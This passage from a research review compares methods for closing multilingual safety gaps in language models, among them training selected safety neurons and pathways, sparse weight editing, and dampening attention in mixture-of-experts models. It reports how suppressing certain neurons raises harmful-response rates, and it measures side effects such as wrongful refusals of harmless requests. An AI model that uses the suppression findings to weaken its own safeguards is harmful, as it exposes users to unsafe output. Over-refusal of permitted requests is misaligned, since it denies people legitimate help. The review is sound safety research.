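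They also conclude that the other languages have no safety mechanism of their own and depend strictly on the one aligned with English. Their Llama results suggest the opposite, because most of the damage occurs only when they also suppress units that English doesn't share. This is some of the better evidence that safety features can belong to particular languages. It would be stronger if they had suppressed the unshared units separately, because the full set is larger and its size could explain some of the extra damage.

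The pathway results are much closer to what we would expect from a shared mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing only the shared pathways weakened safety even more than suppressing all of them, perhaps because suppressing all of them makes the model write more nonsense, which doesn't count as harmful. The two studies' results might differ because feed-forward layers share more between languages than attention does, or because the studies selected units differently.

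Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety gap to a scarcity of safety neurons in languages other than English, and report that languages with more of them have lower harmful-response rates. This is hard to reconcile with their own overlap figures. The lists of neurons for harmful and ordinary requests are the same length, and on average across three models they share 94.7% of their neurons in English and 91.0% in Bengali. Removing the shared neurons should therefore leave 5.3% of the English list and 9.0% of the Bengali one, so Bengali should have about 1.7 times as many safety neurons as English.

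### Results by language

To repair a model, Zhang and colleagues trained its English safety neurons and froze everything else. They used 802 harmful English requests paired with refusals, and translations of these into the other languages. They report updating between 0.51% and 0.57% of the parameters. By their definition, the English safety neurons should make up less than 0.2% of the attention units, so they may have trained a larger set than the paper describes. Miao and colleagues trained the neurons in the English safety pathways in much the same way, updating between 0.46% and 0.71% of the parameters.

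Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the harmful-response rates.

| Language | Before, Zhang | After, shared neurons | Before, Miao | After, pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.8% | 2.2% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 11.7% | 1.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 30.5% | 4.1% | 52.4% | 2.0% |
| Bengali | 65.7% | 6.0% | 49.5% | 10.8% |
| Swahili | – | – | 37.8% | 5.7% |

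The gap between Bengali and English shrank from 56 points to 4 in the shared-neuron study, and from 35 points to about 10 in the pathway study. For the languages in the training data, both repairs close most of the gap on this benchmark.

The Korean rates in the "before" columns differ by 22 points, even though the model, requests and judge are the same, so small differences are weak evidence. Miao and colleagues tested the shared-neuron repair themselves and got an average of 5.3% over the five languages, compared with 4.6% for their own method, a difference of about two requests per language. In Bengali, the shared-neuron repair did slightly better.

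The judge is another source of uncertainty. Miao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier. The two agreed on 97% of English answers but only 67% of Bengali and 65% of Swahili answers. The repaired model scored better than the original with both judges, so the improvement is probably real, but the remaining rate of 5.7% in Swahili could easily be several points off. Both teams also kept the best-performing version from each training run. If they chose it using the test requests, the results would look better than they should.

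### Whether the choice of units matters

If a repair works by strengthening a shared mechanism, its effect should depend on which units are trained. For comparison, both teams also trained the same number of randomly chosen units and, separately, the whole model. The table gives harmful-response rates on MultiJail, averaged over the languages in each study.

| What the researchers trained | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
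|---|---|---|---|
| *Zhang:* nothing | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| English safety neurons | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |
| Random attention units | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| Whole model | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% |
| *Miao:* nothing | 10.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| English safety pathways | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Random pathways | 9.6% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| Whole model | 8.7% | 24.5% | 8.9% |

In Qwen3-8B, the choice of units clearly matters, because training random ones achieved almost nothing in either study. It matters much less in Llama, where random attention units produced 63% of the improvement from the safety neurons, and random pathways produced 85% of the improvement from the selected pathways. Zhang and colleagues call the gains from random units marginal, which is wrong for Llama and for Gemma, where they were 62% of the full gain. Much of the repair in these two models seems to come from the multilingual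 refusals in the training data, regardless of which units are trained.

Ordinary fine-tuning also compares better with repairing selected neurons than either paper suggests. In the shared-neuron study, training all of Llama or Qwen3-8B made the model almost as safe as training only the selected neurons. The study also tested LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Those results are probably unreliable, because they are identical for Gemma and Llama (33.06% on MultiJail and 2.66% on AdvBench-x), which looks like a copying error. Miao and colleagues found that LoRA brought Gemma down to 2.54%, the same as their own method, but it did far worse in Qwen3-8B (24.9%).

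Another control in the pathway study supports selecting units carefully. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the pathway neurons raised the harmful-response rate on AdvBench-x by 61 points. Suppressing other safety neurons of similar importance, but with no links between layers, raised it by only 9. So in this model, how safety neurons connect across layers seems to matter as well as how important each one is.

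### Languages left out of training

Leaving a language out of the training data comes closest to a real test of sharing. Zhang and colleagues did this in Llama for five languages, one at a time. With Bengali left out, the harmful-response rate in Bengali fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one benchmark and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other. The paper seems to have swapped the benchmarks' names in its table of these results, but the reduction is about four-fifths on both. The rates in Thai, Korean and Afrikaans fell to between 2% and 8%, and those in Nepali fell to 6.5% and 14.0%.

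This is good evidence that something carries over between languages, but the improvement in Bengali need not have come from English. Nepali, which is related to Bengali, stayed in the training data when Bengali was left out, and Bengali stayed in when Nepali was left out. Related languages can't be the whole explanation, though, because Thai and Korean also improved and have no close relatives among the training languages. Including Bengali in the training data still made a large difference, lowering the rate to 0.6% and 6.0%.

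Miao and colleagues ran the same kind of test in Gemma, and the average rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate remained highest in Bengali, at 7.3%. In Nepali it fell from 13.7% to 2.9%, although the researchers had suggested that languages with little training text, such as Nepali, may depend more on examples of their own.

Training the same units on English refusals alone gave much less consistent results. The table shows the average harmful-response rate on MultiJail after this training.

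| Study and model | Before | English refusals only | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| Zhang, Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Zhang, Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Miao, Gemma-2-9B | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |

The Llama results support the shared account, since training on English data alone achieved 70% of the full improvement. The Qwen3-8B results count against it, and Miao and colleagues also found no improvement on MultiJail when they trained that model only on English. The Gemma results contradict each other. In the shared-neuron study, English training more than doubled the harmful-response rate, with a rise from 7.8% to 42.9% on AdvBench-x. In the pathway study, it cut the rate by two-thirds. The first team trained attention units and the second trained feed-forward neurons, which may explain the difference, but it is still surprising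 that teaching a model to refuse in English would make it so much less safe.

It is plausible that training on refusals in several languages teaches a model to treat harmful requests alike in any language, and that training on English refusals alone often doesn't. But the training data in both studies consist of harmful requests and safe answers, so the model may partly learn to refuse more in any language other than English. That would lower the harmful-response rate in a language left out of training even if the model had not learned to recognise harm across languages. To rule this out, researchers would have to count refusals of harmless requests in the left-out language, which neither team did.

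### Editing weights without training

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) calculated a change to the weights directly instead of training the model. They looked for safety neurons, which are feed-forward neurons that are much more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but by very different amounts. They also found that high-resource languages shared more safety neurons with each other than low-resource languages shared with English or with each other. They argue that amplification fails where a harmful request activates the wrong neurons, because it only makes the wrong pattern stronger.

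Their edit tries to correct the pattern. It changes the input weights of the safety neurons so that a harmful request in Bengali, for example, activates them as the English version would. Let $X_{\text{harm}}$ contain the inputs that reach these neurons on harmful requests in the other language, $X_{\text{safe}}$ the inputs on harmless requests, and $D$ the difference between the desired activations and the current ones. The edit $\Delta W$ minimises

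$$\lVert X_{\text{harm}}\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards matching the English pattern, the second penalises any effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. The researchers also restrict the edit to a few independent directions. The problem has an exact solution, so the method needs only one calculation and a modest number of example requests.

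The method can strengthen a harm signal that already exists in a language but can't create one, as an invented example with one input and one neuron shows. Suppose a harmful Bengali request gives an input of 2 and the neuron's weight is 0.5, so its activation is 1, while the English version gives an activation of 3. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, if harmless Bengali requests give an input of 0, the best edit adds 1 to the weight. This raises the activation for the harmful request to 3 and leaves it at 0 for harmless ones. But if harmless requests also give an input of 2, the best edit adds only 0.5, and the activation rises from 1 to 2 for harmful and harmless requests alike.

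The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests, machine-translated from English. The table gives the number of unsafe answers an automatic classifier counted before and after the edit.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
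| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 → 17 | 56 → 14 | 182 → 152 | 118 → 81 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 14 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The edit made the models safer in almost every case, but it did little to close the gap between Bengali and English. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the gap grew from 122 requests to 135, because English improved more than Bengali. Both Llama models became slightly less safe in Hebrew. These results are roughly what one would expect if the English pattern helps most in languages that the model already represents similarly to English.

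Training still works better than the edit in most of the Qwen models. The method from *MPO* trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in its dominant one. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced unsafe Bengali answers from 98 to 25, and combining it with the edit reduced them to 11. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the edit left 65 unsafe Bengali answers, compared with 91 for *MPO*.

Liang and colleagues tested their edit on Llama-3.2-1B with two lists of safety neurons. The average rate of unsafe answers was 28.3% without an edit, 17.5% with their own list and 14.9% with a list from another method. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on one particular list. They report no control with random neurons, so it is unclear how much the benefit depends on choosing safety neurons at all.

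### Interventions in mixture-of-experts models

Kompella and Mahajan compared several places to intervene in Sarvam-30B, where harm recognition is largely shared between languages but the experts in the late layers differ. They found that the last layer's experts raise the probability of a refusal while its attention lowers it. Halving that attention output turned 54% of the harmful answers in their test into refusals. Perplexity rose by only 9%, and the model refused one of 35 harmless requests.

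Strengthening the experts was much more damaging. Doubling their output in the last layer partly succeeded on a very small test set, but it more than doubled perplexity and degraded the text. Tripling the output of the shared expert, which processes every token, multiplied perplexity by about 24 and produced no refusals. Changing only a few attention heads had almost no effect on perplexity and none on refusals.

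Strengthening the shared harm direction also made the model refuse, but only when the researchers did so throughout the answer. Strengthening it just once made refusal words more probable at layer 10, but the effect had disappeared by the output. A repair that acts through the harm direction evidently has to stay active while the model writes.

Reducing attention adds nothing specific to Tamil or Hindi, so its success further supports the shared account in the languages Sarvam-30B was built for.

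The same repair may not work in other models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English, the researchers found a similar opposition between late experts and attention. Amplifying the experts raised refusals by 24 points to 59%, but stronger amplification only garbled the model's text. Reducing attention barely changed perplexity, but the researchers don't report a refusal rate for that change.

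### Refusals of harmless requests and other side effects

A model that refuses every request has no safety gap between languages, so closing the gap doesn't show that a repair works unless the model still answers harmless requests. The table gives the main evidence on each method's side effects. The maths and knowledge figures are percentages of correct answers on multilingual tests.

| Repair | Refusals of harmless requests | Ability or fluency |
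|---|---|---|
| Shared safety neurons | A few examples only | Qwen3-8B: maths 55.1 → 56.4, knowledge 85.0 → 84.1 |
| Safety pathways | Gemma 0.8% → 0.4%, Llama 6.4% → 4.0%, Qwen3-8B 1.6% → 5.6% | Llama: maths 40.7 → 40.9, knowledge 51.9 → 51.4 |
| Sparse weight editing | Not measured | Qwen2.5-3B: maths 31.0 → 30.9, knowledge 47.2 → 44.9 |
| Halved last-layer attention, Sarvam-30B | 1 of 35 | Perplexity up 9% |

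The refusal rates for the pathway method come from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The results for Gemma and Llama support Miao and colleagues' conclusion that their method doesn't make models overly cautious. In Qwen3-8B, however, wrong refusals more than tripled, although the model still answered about 94% of the requests. On ordinary knowledge questions, refusals stayed below 0.6% in all three models. XSTest was originally written in English, and the researchers don't break the results down by language, so a rise in wrong refusals in Bengali or Swahili could go unnoticed.

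Zhang and colleagues show a repaired Qwen3-8B giving a recipe for a dessert called a "Chocolate Bomb", but one answer in English is very weak evidence of how the model handles harmless requests in Nepali. The best available comparison is from Aziz and colleagues, who selectively strengthened the refusal direction and found that wrong refusals in low-resource languages rose only slightly.

The clearest advantage of training only selected neurons is that it preserves general ability. After Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma on their refusals, its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 79% to 13%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had probably started refusing ordinary questions or stopped answering in the required format. Training only the safety neurons left the score at 79%. Sparse weight editing needs more care, because its side effects depend on the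 examples used to protect ordinary behaviour. When Liang and colleagues edited Llama-3.2-1B using the full set of examples, its maths score stayed at about 18%, but it fell to 11% or almost zero when they used only part of the set.

Researchers have paid less attention to language quality. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that changing safety features that resemble language features can make a model answer in the wrong language, but none of these repair studies reports how often that happens. Garbled answers could also be counted as successful repairs. Miao and colleagues included Bengali and Swahili in their tests of maths and knowledge, which provides some reassurance. Kompella and Mahajan measured perplexity on English text, which can't show whether the model's Tamil or Malayalam got worse.

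The repair studies also don't cover Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, where researchers have measured some of the largest gaps. Ivanova strengthened the English refusal direction in Bashkir and Tajik and got only a partial recovery, so good results in Bengali or Swahili may not carry over to those languages.
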